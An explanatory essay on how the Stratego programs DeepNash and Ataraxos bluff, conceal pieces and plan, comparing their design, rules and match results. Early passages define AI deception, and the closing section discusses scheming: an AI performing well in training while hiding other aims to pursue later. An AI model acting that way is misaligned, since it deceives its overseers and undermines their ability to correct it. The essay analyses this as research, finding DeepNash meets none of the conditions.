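An equilibrium player may still gain from an opponent's false belief. Ferguson and Ferguson call a strategy a "mistake" if it lets some optimal opponent score more than the value of the game. Neither retreating nor attacking is a mistake in the chase game, but full Stratego offers many more ways to respond. The human who sent a Spy to ambush the Scout may have made a mistake in this sense, or may have taken a sensible gamble and lost.

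*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) gives a more detailed definition, adapted from research on animal signals. An AI system deceives a person if the person notices a signal from the system, responds in a way that benefits the system and would make sense if the signal meant X, and X is false. The definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or intentions.

Suppose Blue's Scout chases a Red piece to signal "this piece is the Marshal". If Red retreats, Blue has deceived Red, because the signal is false and Red's response makes sense given its meaning and benefits Blue. If Red instead attacks and captures the Scout, the failed bluff doesn't count as deception. *Alignment of Language Agents* also treats an untrue signal as an error if it brings no benefit to the AI system.

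*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception more loosely, as a misrepresentation that can cause some behavior in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. A failed chase would count because it could have worked. Applying either definition requires deciding what a chase means.

If a chase means "this piece has a one-in-three chance of being the Marshal", that message is true, and Blue hasn't deceived anyone. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) discusses a general version of this puzzle, which it credits to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. If a signal's meaning comes entirely from the conditions that lead someone to send it, in a sense every signal is honest.

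According to the paper, a signal can keep its usual meaning even if some people misuse it. If a seller labels 2 kg of rice as 5 kg, the buyer decides that this seller is dishonest, not that "5 kg" now means 2 kg, because the label still means what other people use it to mean.

This answer works better for DeepNash's games against people than for its training games. In self-play, DeepNash's opponent was a copy of itself, which could learn from those games how often a chasing piece was really a Marshal. The people on Gravon had learned to interpret chases from other human players, and they had no record of how often DeepNash bluffed. If human players chase Colonels with Marshals more often than DeepNash does, the same chase could mislead a person without misleading a copy of DeepNash.

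On this view, the first published example is the strongest case for deception, provided the opponent was convinced that the Scout was the Marshal. The opponent responded as if it were, and DeepNash gained a Spy. The example with the Marshal is less clear. Moving the Marshal like a Spy could count as a misleading signal, but if DeepNash moved it in the usual way, the opponent was wrong because they suspected a bluff that wasn't there. The third example doesn't give enough information about the opponent's belief to decide.

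Calling a bluff deceptive doesn't mean it was morally wrong. *The Moral Poker Face* describes bluffing as acceptable deception in games such as poker, where the players know it is part of the game. People usually lack that shared knowledge in everyday life, but Stratego players have it, and they hide their own pieces from the start. The human in the first example was also trying to trick DeepNash, by leading what seemed to be its Marshal into a hidden Spy.

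## How could DeepNash keep a bluff consistent over a long game?

A bluff works only while a piece behaves like the rank it imitates. If a Scout chases a Colonel as if it were the Marshal, then later ignores an easy chance to capture that Colonel, an attentive opponent will stop treating it as a threat. DeepNash's moves therefore had to be consistent with ones it had made much earlier. But its input includes only the last 40 moves, about a tenth of an average game.

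### What remains of a bluff after 60 moves

Of the 82 grids in the input, 12 show the true ranks of DeepNash's own pieces, 12 give the odds of each rank for the opponent's pieces, and 12 give the odds that the opponent could work out for DeepNash's pieces. Another 40 each show one recent move by marking the square a piece left and the square it entered. Two grids track how close the game is to the two automatic draw limits. The last four show the lakes, the phase of the game and the current step in choosing a move.

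The grids that show what the opponent can deduce about DeepNash's army matter most for bluffing. Suppose 12 of DeepNash's movable pieces are unrevealed, including the Marshal. The grids then give each of these pieces that has moved a 1/12 chance of being the Marshal. Once the Marshal fights, that chance is zero for all the others for the rest of the game, so the network's input shows that none of them can still pass for the Marshal.

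These odds depend only on what the rules allow. A piece that has chased a Colonel across the board gets the same 1/12 probability as one that has moved back and forth behind its own lines, so only the grids of recent moves distinguish the two.

Suppose a Scout chases a known Colonel from move 100 to move 118. By move 160, DeepNash's input goes back only to move 120, so it no longer includes any of the chase. The table compares what remains in that input with the input that Sokota and colleagues designed for Ataraxos.

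| Fact about the Scout at move 160 | DeepNash's input | Ataraxos's input |
|---|---|---|
| It is a Scout | Yes | Yes |
| It has moved but is still unrevealed | Yes | Yes |
| Under the rules, it could be the Marshal | Yes | Yes |
| It once threatened a known Colonel | No | Yes |
| It once passed up an attack on a known Colonel | Only through a rule added for matches | Yes |
| It started the game on a particular square | No | Yes |
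| The chase ended on move 118 | No | No |

Ataraxos's input covers the last 32 moves, fewer than DeepNash's, but it also includes a record of each surviving piece for the whole game. The record includes which ranks the piece has threatened, run away from or declined to attack, but not when it did so.

Without such a record, DeepNash can waste a successful bluff. If the opponent still thinks the Scout is the Marshal, they will keep the Colonel away from it. But nothing in DeepNash's input shows that the opponent believes this, so the network has less reason to avoid a long move that would reveal the piece as a Scout. DeepNash can also repeat a failed bluff by chasing the Colonel with a piece that the opponent already knows isn't the Marshal.

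The network must use the same policy for all histories that lead to the same input. Suppose a position is worth +0.2 to DeepNash if the opponent fears the Scout and −0.1 if the opponent has seen through the bluff. If the first case makes up 30% of these positions in training, the best single estimate is −0.01, which is wrong in both cases. The board may offer some clues, since a piece deep in enemy territory probably advanced boldly, but it can't show everything that happened on the way.

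### Patience without a stored plan

The design in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* has no place to store a plan, so the network chooses each move afresh from the current input. To keep its General hidden for 100 turns, DeepNash has to make that choice again on every turn.

DeepNash can play consistently even though it chooses each move afresh. If hiding the General is a good idea because the enemy Marshal is still unrevealed, that reason will usually still apply on the next turn. By responding to similar positions in similar ways, the network can play patiently for many turns.

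Random choice makes a bluff harder to maintain. If the network had a 2% chance on each turn of attacking with the General, the piece would stay hidden for 100 such turns only 13% of the time. In matches, the team used a filter that drops choices below 3%, which would eliminate this risk. DeepMind's researchers added the filter to prevent blunders, but it also helps DeepNash keep pieces hidden. A 4% chance would pass the filter, and rounding could raise it to 1/16. The General would then stay hidden for 20 turns only about 27% of the time.

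Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player who chooses at random on each turn can do as well as one who picks a complete plan at random before the game, provided the player remembers everything they have seen and done. The theory in the DeepNash preprint assumes this memory, known as perfect recall, but the network's input doesn't provide it.

In the chase game from the previous section, the equilibrium is for Marshals to always chase the Colonel and for Scouts to chase half the time. Suppose the Colonel comes within reach of the same piece twice, 60 moves apart. If the piece didn't chase the first time, the opponent knows it is a Scout, so chasing the second time won't work as a bluff. A player who remembers the first meeting will leave the Colonel alone, but one who doesn't might again chase half the time. A quarter of Scouts would then hold back the first time and chase the second time.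 If each of those Scouts loses 1 point, a player without memory loses an average of 0.25 points per Scout.

Self-play may not correct this mistake. DeepNash trained against a copy of itself with the same 40-move limit, so its opponent had no record of the first meeting either. Human players can remember that meeting and might exploit an inconsistency that rarely hurt DeepNash in training.

### Did the network have another kind of memory?

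One phrase in the preprint suggests that DeepNash might have had some memory beyond its 40-move record. The description of how the training program processes complete games mentions recomputing the "network (LSTM) state" at each step. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a network component that carries information from one step to the next. With one, DeepNash could in principle have kept track of a chase after its moves dropped out of the record.

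But the detailed description of the network lists only convolutional layers and similar components, with nothing that carries information between turns. The team also reports that the input sometimes lacked enough history to assess a position, and suggests that designs with longer memory could improve the program considerably. The final DeepNash therefore probably had no LSTM, although the team never states this directly in the preprint. The phrase may be left over from an earlier version or from training software built for several kinds of network.

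A longer memory does not always help. Sokota and colleagues found that processing the sequence of past positions improved the part of Ataraxos that predicts hidden ranks, but they saw no similar gain in choosing moves after accounting for the extra computation. They think such designs could be stronger with more computing power.

### The rules added for matches

DeepMind's team changed how DeepNash played in matches with five sets of rules, several of which affect how long a bluff can last.

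| Rule | What it does | Likely effect on a long bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Probability filter | Drops unlikely choices and rounds the rest | Prevents a small random chance from ending it |
| Threat limit | Restricts repeated threats against the same piece in one small area | Cuts some chases short |
| Eagerness | Makes an automatic draw appear closer | Encourages DeepNash to use a secret sooner |
| Memory rule | Rules out certain ranks for pieces that decline certain attacks | Discourages bluffs that the opponent can see through |
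| Value bounds | Removes moves that look bad even under favorable assumptions | Usually leaves the bluff alone |

The eagerness rule speeds up the clock for moves without an attack. If r is the fraction of the 200-move limit that has passed, the network receives

1 − (1 − r)²

After 20 quiet moves, it gets the value that normally means 38 quiet moves. The change discourages draws, but it also makes patience look less useful because there seems to be less time left to benefit from a hidden piece. Sokota and colleagues instead dealt with slow play during training, by ending games after 100 moves without a battle. They found that this produced a stronger program, even though the limit in matches was 200.

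#### The memory rule

The memory rule deals most directly with inconsistent bluffs. It assumes that when a capture is safe, a General will take a known Colonel and a Marshal will take a known General or Colonel. It also assumes that a Spy will always attack a known Marshal. If a piece passes up such a chance, the rule excludes that possible rank for the rest of the game.

Suppose DeepNash's Scout moves next to a known, unprotected Colonel and the Colonel stays where it is. Attacking would lose the Scout. If DeepNash doesn't attack, the rule sets the Scout's chances of being the Marshal or the General to zero in the grids that show what the opponent can deduce. The network then has good reason not to repeat the bluff with that Scout, even 100 moves later.

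The preprint reports that the rule worked mostly through these grids and avoided "some types of inconsistent bluffing". The rule tracks only a few ways for a piece to lose credibility. A Scout that ran from a Sergeant 60 moves ago has also behaved unlike a Marshal, but the rule doesn't record that. It also doesn't record that a chase succeeded and left the opponent afraid of the Scout.

The rule can also be wrong, because a player may pass up a safe capture of a Colonel with the Marshal to keep the Marshal hidden. DeepNash would then treat the Marshal as a weaker piece, and an opponent who knew about the rule could exploit this.

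#### The value-bounds rule

The value-bounds rule is the two-step check for obvious mistakes. If DeepNash attacks an unknown piece, the program assumes the piece has the rank that is best for DeepNash. It then finds the opponent's most damaging reply among those that are safe for the opponent whatever the hidden ranks are.

This definition of a safe reply keeps the rule from rejecting bluffs. When a Scout moves next to a known Colonel, the Colonel could capture it, but as far as the opponent can tell, the Scout might be the Marshal. Attacking it therefore isn't safe, and the rule ignores that reply. A check based on the Scout's true rank would count the capture as a threat and might reject the move.

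The rule is also lenient toward sacrifices made for information. If a Captain attacks a piece that could be either a Sergeant or the Marshal, the program assumes it will find the Sergeant, so the check usually won't block the attack, even though it doesn't account for the possible value of finding the Marshal. The team points out that the check's estimates don't show which of the acceptable moves is best.

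### How much of the behavior did DeepNash learn?

The preprint concludes that DeepNash plays without "any form of search or explicit opponent modelling". That is accurate for the training, but not quite for the program that played people on Gravon, because the value-bounds rule is a very shallow search and the memory rule is a simple model of how opponents behave. Sokota and colleagues still describe DeepNash as having "effectively" done without search in matches, which seems fair, since the value-bounds rule would have affected fewer than three of its turns in a game of average length.

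None of the rules makes DeepNash chase a Colonel with a Scout or keep its General hidden. They mostly remove options or change the network's input, so the tendency to bluff almost certainly came from self-play. The evidence that self-play also keeps a bluff consistent over a long game is weaker, because the team saw DeepNash fail at this in matches against people and wrote a rule to reduce the failures. All the published bluffs come from games played with such rules in place, and the team didn't publish what the network would have done without them.

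It is hard to tell how much the rules helped. When DeepNash played a version of itself without the memory and value-bounds rules, neither rule raised its win rate significantly. That is unsurprising for inconsistent bluffs, because the opponent had no long record of the game to detect them with. The team believed that both rules prevented mistakes against people, but it doesn't compare matches against people with and without the rules, or say how often the memory rule changed a move.

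Vincent de Boer, the former world champion, worked with DeepMind from June 2021, about ten months before the Gravon matches. He played against successive versions to look for weaknesses, and the team added the value-bounds rule after these sessions exposed occasional mistakes that could decide a game. As DeepMind says, DeepNash's network learned without human games, but de Boer helped decide what the finished program needed.

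### Could the network plan within a single turn?

A program without a search procedure might still learn to plan inside its network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such planning in a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so looking ahead is useful.

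The researchers counted a program as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses those evaluations to choose an action. Good play alone doesn't meet this definition, because a program might choose the same moves using learned rules of thumb.

The researchers first trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the program's future behavior from its internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave it, and in which direction. Another did the same for the player's movements. Both did much better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the researchers made the program wait five turns before acting.

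The researchers then changed the network's internal activity to test whether the program relied on these routes. In 200 levels with a short path and a longer one, they made changes that favored the longer path. The program took that path and solved the level 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they changed, compared with roughly 30% after random changes of similar size. Redirecting a box worked 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. This is strong evidence that the program used the routes to decide where to go.

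That program carries information from one turn to the next, which DeepNash probably didn't. But Bush and colleagues also tested a network of 24 residual blocks without this memory, which is closer to DeepNash's design. Predictions about the boxes improved up to about the tenth block, and predictions about the player's movements up to about the sixteenth. The network seemed to work out where the boxes should go and then how the player should move, within one turn. The researchers call these results preliminary, and in two of the four examples they show, the network had not found a working plan by the tenth block.

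If DeepNash's network did something similar, it could have rebuilt a plan on each turn without storing it. But it would still lack any facts that had dropped out of its input, so a new plan for a Scout might make sense on the current board and yet conflict with what the opponent saw 60 moves earlier.

Planning in Stratego is also much harder than in Sokoban, where the player sees everything and nothing moves unless the player moves it. A plan to keep the General hidden for 100 moves has to allow for unknown pieces and the opponent's replies. In a simplified Pac-Man game with ghosts that chase the player, Bush and colleagues found little sign of the movement predictions they had found in Sokoban. They had more success when they looked for predictions that appear to cover only the next 16 steps. They say it remains unknown whether programs of this general kind can learn to plan in any environment.

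DeepNash may not have needed to plan. Training could have taught it that positions with a hidden General tend to end in wins, and the network could act on that without representing any later move. No one can tell from its games alone whether it was doing this or planning.

Nobody appears to have published a study of DeepNash's internal activity. It may be too late to do one, since DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that the code no longer works. Research on Sokoban has continued, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a recurrent network plans in that game.

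Ataraxos, another Stratego program, would be easier to study than DeepNash because its code is public. Researchers could switch off its search and train a probe on the network's activity to predict whether each unrevealed piece will still be unrevealed 100 moves later. If the probe did much better than one trained only on the network's input, they could alter the activity so that it represented the General as about to be exposed anyway. If the network had been declining a capture to keep the General hidden over the long term, it should then become more willing to take the piece.

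## How strong was this play, and do stronger programs play the same way?

DeepNash's bluffs and sacrifices matter more if they were part of strong play, because a weak player can also chase pieces at random and lose a Colonel by accident. DeepNash beat every program it met and most of its human opponents, but in 2023 it lost to most of the leading players who played it. Two years later, Ataraxos beat the most successful Stratego player in history by a wide margin. Players who have studied or faced Ataraxos have described its style, so we can compare it with DeepMind's account of DeepNash.

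### DeepNash's results

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs. Google DeepMind (2022) pointed out that several had won the Computer Stratego World Championship. But none played much above amateur level, so these results don't show how DeepNash compares with a strong human. Ataraxos won 97 of 100 games against one of these programs, Celsius1.1, while DeepNash won 97.9%. Sokota and colleagues say that scores this close to 100% are useful only as a sanity check.

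The more informative test took place on Gravon in April 2022. DeepNash won 42 of the 50 ranked games that its team counted, or 84%, and reached third place in the site's rankings. Google DeepMind described its opponents as "top expert human players".

Sokota and colleagues dispute that description. By 2022 most players had left Gravon, and its final ranking for that year lists only 25 people. Those who remained were far weaker than the best players, and they may not have tried their hardest in one-off online games. They didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for the weaknesses that programs tend to have. Someone who did find a weakness couldn't know that DeepNash would still have it in the next game.

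These critics built the rival program, so they had an interest in playing down DeepNash's result. Their point about effort is also a guess, and hiding DeepNash's identity also let the team see how people normally play against it. But the short ranking list is hard to dismiss, and DeepNash's later record supports the critics.

At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games against people and lost 9. Sokota and colleagues take these figures from a Stratego News report headlined "DeepNash surprises top Stratego players". The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer* reports that Vincent de Boer said, after DeepMind announced DeepNash, that he would trust it to do well at a human world championship. It did do well overall, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced, including Pim Niemeijer, who later played Ataraxos, so its play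 was expert rather than superhuman.

The criticism of the Gravon test also applies to the three published bluffs, which all come from that test. A bluff can fool an opponent who has never seen how the player bluffs. A better test of whether DeepNash bluffed at a sound rate would use opponents who had played it many times, knew its strategy was fixed and tried to exploit it.

### How Ataraxos chooses a move

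Sokota and colleagues first posted their work on Ataraxos in November 2025. *Nature* published a revised version under a new title in its October 1, 2026 issue, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*.

Like DeepNash, Ataraxos learned through self-play, but it uses three separate neural networks. The setup network places the 40 pieces. The move network chooses moves and estimates the final result. The belief network predicts the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces.

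Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos has a belief network, which was trained on positions from Ataraxos's own games, where the true ranks were available. The network predicts the ranks of the hidden pieces one at a time, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones. For example, after it predicts that one piece is the Marshal, its later predictions can reflect that there isn't another.

Before each move, Ataraxos searches as follows:

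1. The belief network generates possible sets of ranks for the hidden pieces, with likelier sets appearing more often.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays on from these imagined positions for up to 40 plies, or 20 moves by each side. The move network chooses for both players.
3. The program averages the move network's estimates of the final result across the positions it reaches.
4. It shifts the move network's probabilities towards the moves with better averages, then picks a move at random from the new probabilities.

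Scouting looks worthless in simulations whose players can already see the hidden ranks. Ataraxos can avoid that error because its move network uses only what each player would know. In the earlier example with the Marshal and the Captain, the simulated player would wait for a Scout to identify the pieces before attacking with the General. The search therefore counts the value of what the Scout finds, as long as the benefit comes within 40 plies or the network's final estimate reflects it.

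The fourth step limits how far the search can depart from what the network learned. It penalizes differences from the network's policy, π_net, and more weakly from a policy that moves at random, π_rand. With the settings that Ataraxos used against Niemeijer, the new probabilities work out as

π(a) ∝ [π_net(a)^0.02 × π_rand(a)^0.002 × e^Q(a)]^(1/0.022)

Here Q(a) is the average estimate for move a, and ∝ means that the program scales the results to add up to 1.

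Suppose Ataraxos has only two moves, a bluff that the network would choose 10% of the time and a quiet move it would choose 90% of the time. Assume the random policy gives them equal probability and values run from −1 to +1. If the search rates the moves equally, Ataraxos bluffs about 12% of the time. If it rates the bluff 0.02 higher, equivalent to one extra win in 100 games, that rises to 25%. With an advantage of 0.1, it rises to 93%. Ataraxos can therefore mix bluffs with quiet moves when their values are close, and strongly favor the better one when the difference is large.

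### What happens when the opponent plays differently

The belief network was trained on games between copies of Ataraxos, so its guesses reflect how Ataraxos would have played the opponent's pieces. A person may play quite differently. Sokota and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to help it handle unfamiliar cases.

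A belief network that learned from equilibrium play can misjudge a human who plays differently. In the game where a Marshal or a Scout chases a Colonel, the network would give a chaser a one-in-three chance of being the Marshal. If a cautious human chased with only a tenth of their Scouts, the true chance would be 71%.

If Ataraxos attacked half of all chasers, as the equilibrium requires, the human would average 0.6 points per position despite the mistake, the same as with perfect play. But Ataraxos could hold this cautious human to 0.28 points by always retreating.

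How the pieces are set up also matters. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the setup network with random arrangements in one training run, the program's improvement leveled off. They say this happened because random setups are weak and because training on them gives the move network a poor basis for inferring what opponents' pieces are.

### The series against Pim Niemeijer

Niemeijer has won four world championships and 15 Dutch national championships, and has spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. He played Ataraxos in July 2025, according to Clubic. Sokota and colleagues spread the 20 games over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare, and told him the program would not adapt to his play. They paid him $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

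Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four, a score of 85% if draws count as half a win. Max Roelofs, three times a runner-up at the world championship, says margins between top human players are very small because nobody can avoid taking risks.

If we leave out the draws, Ataraxos won 15 of 16 games. A player with an even chance in each game would do at least that well with probability

(16 + 1) / 2^16 = 17 / 65,536 ≈ 0.026%

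This figure assumes that the games were independent, but Niemeijer could learn from one game and change his approach in the next, which should have helped him. De Boer, who had worked on DeepNash, thought Ataraxos had a large handicap because only its opponent could adapt.

Niemeijer might have done better with more time, although the time limit was the usual one for online play. Each player had 15 minutes plus three free seconds per move, the default on Strategus, the website that hosted the series. That comes to less than eight seconds per move in a game of average length, while Ataraxos needed only about 1.26 seconds on average.

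After the series, anyone attending the 2025 World Championship could play Ataraxos, and it won 38 games and lost two. Those figures come from the researchers, who describe a range of players and styles. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) gives 39 wins and describes the opponents as first-rate players.

These games are the closest thing to a direct comparison with DeepNash, which won 19 of 28 games at the same event two years earlier. If the two programs were equally strong and faced equally strong opponents, a gap this large in Ataraxos's favor would appear by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The programs played different people, so this is only a rough guide. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match between the programs and offered to build the software for it, but the DeepNash code no longer ran.

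Training Ataraxos's setup and move networks took one week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, and training its belief network took another four days on four of them. At 2025 prices, this costs less than $8,000, a tiny fraction of the estimated cost of training DeepNash. The Ataraxos figure covers one complete training run but not the experiments that led to the final design.

### What the search adds

Sokota and colleagues rated different versions of Ataraxos on the Elo scale, best known from chess, to measure how much the search and the belief network contribute. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them.

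| Version of Ataraxos | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| 40-ply search, uninformed guesses about hidden pieces | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| 10-ply search, belief network | 2189 | 2165–2215 |
| 40-ply search, belief network (used against Niemeijer) | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| The same, with no penalty for departing from the move network | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

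The full search added 123 Elo points, equivalent to scoring about 67% against the version without search. This percentage is rough because the researchers warn that Elo is a flawed measure for Stratego, where random play can narrow the margins between players.

The gain from searching fell from 123 points to 53 with uninformed guesses. These guesses assume the opponent set up and moved at random, so they ignore whatever a purposeful player's choices reveal. The 70-point difference gives an idea of how much Ataraxos gains by interpreting its opponent's behavior. The two intervals overlap slightly, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 130 points.

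The length of the search seems to matter less. Looking only 10 plies ahead lowered the rating by 29 points, well within the uncertainty. Even 40 plies cover only about a tenth of an average-length game. If Ataraxos keeps a piece hidden for 200 moves, that behavior must come mostly from what its move network learned, as it had to with DeepNash.

When the search can overrule that learning freely (last row of the table), the rating drops 362 points below that of the move network alone. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits quirks of the move network, which plays the opponent in every simulation, and that real opponents don't share these quirks. The formula for the new probabilities also suggests that Ataraxos would almost stop randomizing without the penalty, because an advantage of only 0.02 would favor one move over another by about 22,000 to 1. An opponent could then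 learn which pieces it uses to bluff.

### Strong play without search in a shorter game

The same team also built a program for Barrage Stratego, in which each player has eight pieces. According to Sokota and colleagues, this version requires more risk, bluffing and sandbagging (playing a strong piece as if it were weak). They tested the program against three of the four top-ranked players, each a two-time Barrage world champion. The belief network was still in training when the matches began, so the program used only its setup and move networks for the first three series.

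| Version | Opponent (ranking) | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | Axel Hangg (4th) | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Without search | Sébastien Crot (3rd) | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Without search | Pim Niemeijer (1st) | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| With search | Pim Niemeijer (1st) | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The program's result against Niemeijer without search was close. If two equal players had played the 47 decisive games, one of them would have done at least this well more than a quarter of the time. But the first three series together show that a program can beat leading players at a game full of bluffs without searching or explicitly guessing what their pieces are, much as DeepNash tried to do in the full game. With search, the program improved from 55% to 67% against Niemeijer, even though he had already played 50 games against a similar opponent.

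### Does Ataraxos play like DeepNash?

Sokota and colleagues collected players' impressions of how Ataraxos plays, but no counts support them. People who watch a program beat the best player in the world are likely to see skill in whatever it does. The published evidence on DeepNash's style is also thin, because most of it is positions that its own team chose.

According to the players, Ataraxos uses certain bluffs less often than people do but makes others that people consider far too risky. DeepNash's published bluffs with Scouts risked little, and nobody outside DeepMind knows how common they were, so they don't fit either description well. The players' remark fits the theory of the chase game, in which the right rate of bluffing depends heavily on the stakes. A person who bluffs at a similar rate everywhere will bluff too often in some positions and not enough in others.

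Ataraxos also tends to keep its Scouts until late in the game. This could help it bluff, because an unrevealed Scout can still pass for the Marshal or the Spy, as DeepNash's did in two of the three published examples. But Scouts are also useful late in the game because they can move a long way across an emptier board to test an unknown piece or reach an unprotected Flag. We can't tell from the remark which of these uses explains why Ataraxos keeps them.

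Players found it hard to work out the ranks of Ataraxos's pieces from how they moved. DeepNash's opponents had a similar problem when one sent a Spy to ambush a Scout and another attacked the Marshal with a Colonel. Ataraxos's setups make the task harder because they are less predictable than people's. It surrounds its Flag with Bombs only about two-thirds of the time, so an opponent who finds a cluster of Bombs can't be sure that the Flag is behind them. It also places strong pieces at or near the front more often than people do.

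DeepNash and Ataraxos have different reported strengths in handling information. In DeepMind's example of a good exchange, DeepNash ended up behind in material but ahead in information. The players say that Ataraxos is unusually good at playing when its opponent knows more about its pieces than it knows about the opponent's. Infobae reports that Gabriele Farina, who helped build Ataraxos, told MIT News that people may become alarmed when their most valuable piece is exposed, while Ataraxos doesn't overcorrect or give away its other secrets.

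If these descriptions are right, exposing a strong piece may put Ataraxos at less of a disadvantage than it would a weaker player. Ataraxos might then capture a Captain with a hidden General more often than DeepNash would, or it might expose the General just as rarely but play better when it has to. Nobody has compared the two programs in the same positions.

Some players think Ataraxos takes arrogant gambles and is unnaturally lucky. It could seem lucky because its attacks are more likely to succeed than players think. If a player thinks an attack has a 50% chance of success and the true chance is 70%, ten such attacks will succeed seven times on average, two more than the player expects.

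The programs are most alike in behavior that people dislike. Ataraxos stalls and pesters its opponent when it is behind, which some players find rude. DeepNash's repeated threats also annoyed its opponents. Both habits can be explained without hidden information, since a draw is better than a loss and delaying gives the opponent more chances to make a mistake.

The programs differ more in how they handle draws. DeepNash sometimes drew games it could have won. Ataraxos is more willing than people to accept a draw early in the game if making progress would put it at a disadvantage. The players give the eleventh game against Niemeijer as an example.

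### Hiding and scouting in other games

Unlike Stratego, which hides the identities of the opponent's pieces, Fog of War chess hides their locations. Players see only the squares that their own pieces could move to, and they win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) present Obscuro, which they call the first superhuman program for this game, in *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games*. In their experiments, Obscuro was significantly stronger than the best earlier program and than human players, including the world's best.

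Zhang and Sandholm note that players of the game must reason about gathering information, what the opponent knows and what a move signals. Obscuro's results suggest that it does this well overall, but its wins don't show how often it moved a piece just to see more of the board.

Information also goes out of date faster in Fog of War chess than in Stratego. A player who spots a queen may lose sight of it on the next turn, whereas a Stratego player who identifies the Marshal knows which piece it is for the rest of the game. The Stratego player has longer to use the information, so they can justify a larger sacrifice to get it.

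Ataraxos's search makes a single adjustment to the network's policy, which limits how much it can gain from extra computing power. Sokota and colleagues suggest that the search improvements behind Obscuro, a program for a different game, might remove that limit.

Generals.io games are closer in length to Stratego games. Each player has a general hidden on a map and wins by capturing the other's. Players see only their own territory and the squares around it, but a public scoreboard shows each player's army size and amount of land. Straka and colleagues' program finished first in all ten weekly rankings during its two months on the game's public ladder and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games.

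Players of this game can also accept an early loss for a later gain. A player loses 40 to 50 units capturing a neutral castle, which then produces one unit every two turns. The castle therefore takes 80 to 100 turns to replace those units, and the player has a weaker army in the meantime. The program's self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average, so a castle captured early has plenty of time to produce more units than it took to capture.

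The program learned from wins and losses alone. An untrained program playing at random almost never finds a distant general, so Straka and colleagues first placed the two generals two to six squares apart, then increased the distance in stages to between 17 and 28 squares.

The team also tested whether rewarding intermediate progress would help. After 24 hours of training, programs with these extra rewards led those without them by an average of 150 Elo points. After 48 hours, the lead had shrunk to 90 points, and the best program without extra rewards had overtaken two of the four with them. The researchers expect the gap to narrow further with more training. In this game, at least, rewarding only the final result seems to slow learning at first without preventing it.

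Straka and colleagues mention feints, in which a threat on one side hides an attack on the other, as a natural part of Generals.io, but they don't measure how often their program uses them. They do provide some evidence of how it tracks what it can't see. One of the network's 56 attention heads, components that determine which parts of the input it uses, seems to follow the likely location of the enemy general.

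The researchers divided the map into 64 blocks and checked this head over 2,048 self-play games. After the armies had met but before the program had seen the enemy general, the head focused most strongly on the correct block on 32% of turns and was within one block on 79%. Random guessing would achieve 1.6% and 12%. The researchers caution that they haven't shown the program uses this estimate to choose its moves.

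The program had no separate network for guessing hidden information, so the estimate must have developed either because it helped in training or as a by-product of something else that did. DeepNash also lacked such a network and could have learned to estimate the enemy Marshal's position in the same way.

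## What does Stratego add to the evidence on deferred payoff?

Some AI safety researchers worry about a system that behaves well during training because it has other aims and expects to pursue them later. Such a system would have to accept losses now for a gain that might be months away, and hide its aims until then. DeepNash also hid information and won after losing pieces early, so its games might show whether ordinary training can produce that kind of patience.

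Safety researchers have made little use of DeepNash, and none appears to have cited it as evidence about deferred payoff. The nearest thing to a citation is in *Alignment*, a section of Dan Hendrycks's online AI safety textbook. The answer to a review question about why an AI system might learn to deceive mentions a Stratego program that learned to bluff without being explicitly trained to. The description fits DeepNash, but the answer doesn't name it. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, is a more common example of learned deception. Park and colleagues describe how it learned to send forces to an area as a distraction when it wasn't going to attack there.

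### What scheming would require

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later. He puts the chance of this at about 25% for an AI system that is somewhat more capable than people, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and was trained with standard methods on long real-world tasks. He calls the number a gut estimate. In his account, scheming has three requirements:

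- The system understands that it is in training and knows what the training rewards.
- It cares about what happens after the period that the training rewards, which Carlsmith calls having "beyond-episode goals".
- It does well in training because it expects this to give it, or other AI systems, more power to serve those goals.

DeepNash meets none of these conditions. Its input describes the board and recent moves, and contains nothing about training or the world outside the game. At most, DeepNash can show whether training produces an ability to wait and conceal, which a schemer would also need.

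The second requirement depends on what counts as an episode. Carlsmith is more interested in the "incentivized episode", the stretch of time over which training penalizes a system for ignoring the consequences of its actions. This can differ from a unit with a natural beginning and end, such as a game of chess. He shows the difference with an experiment by Krueger and colleagues, in which an agent could each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Simple policy-gradient methods learned to take the point, but Q-learning sometimes learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time, even though it was set up to ignore rewards from later days.

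DeepNash's incentivized episode seems to be one game, since the published formulas carry nothing from one game to the next. If DeepNash lost a game in a way that made its training partner play worse in later games, it would get −1 for the loss and no credit for the later wins, so training would discourage that strategy.

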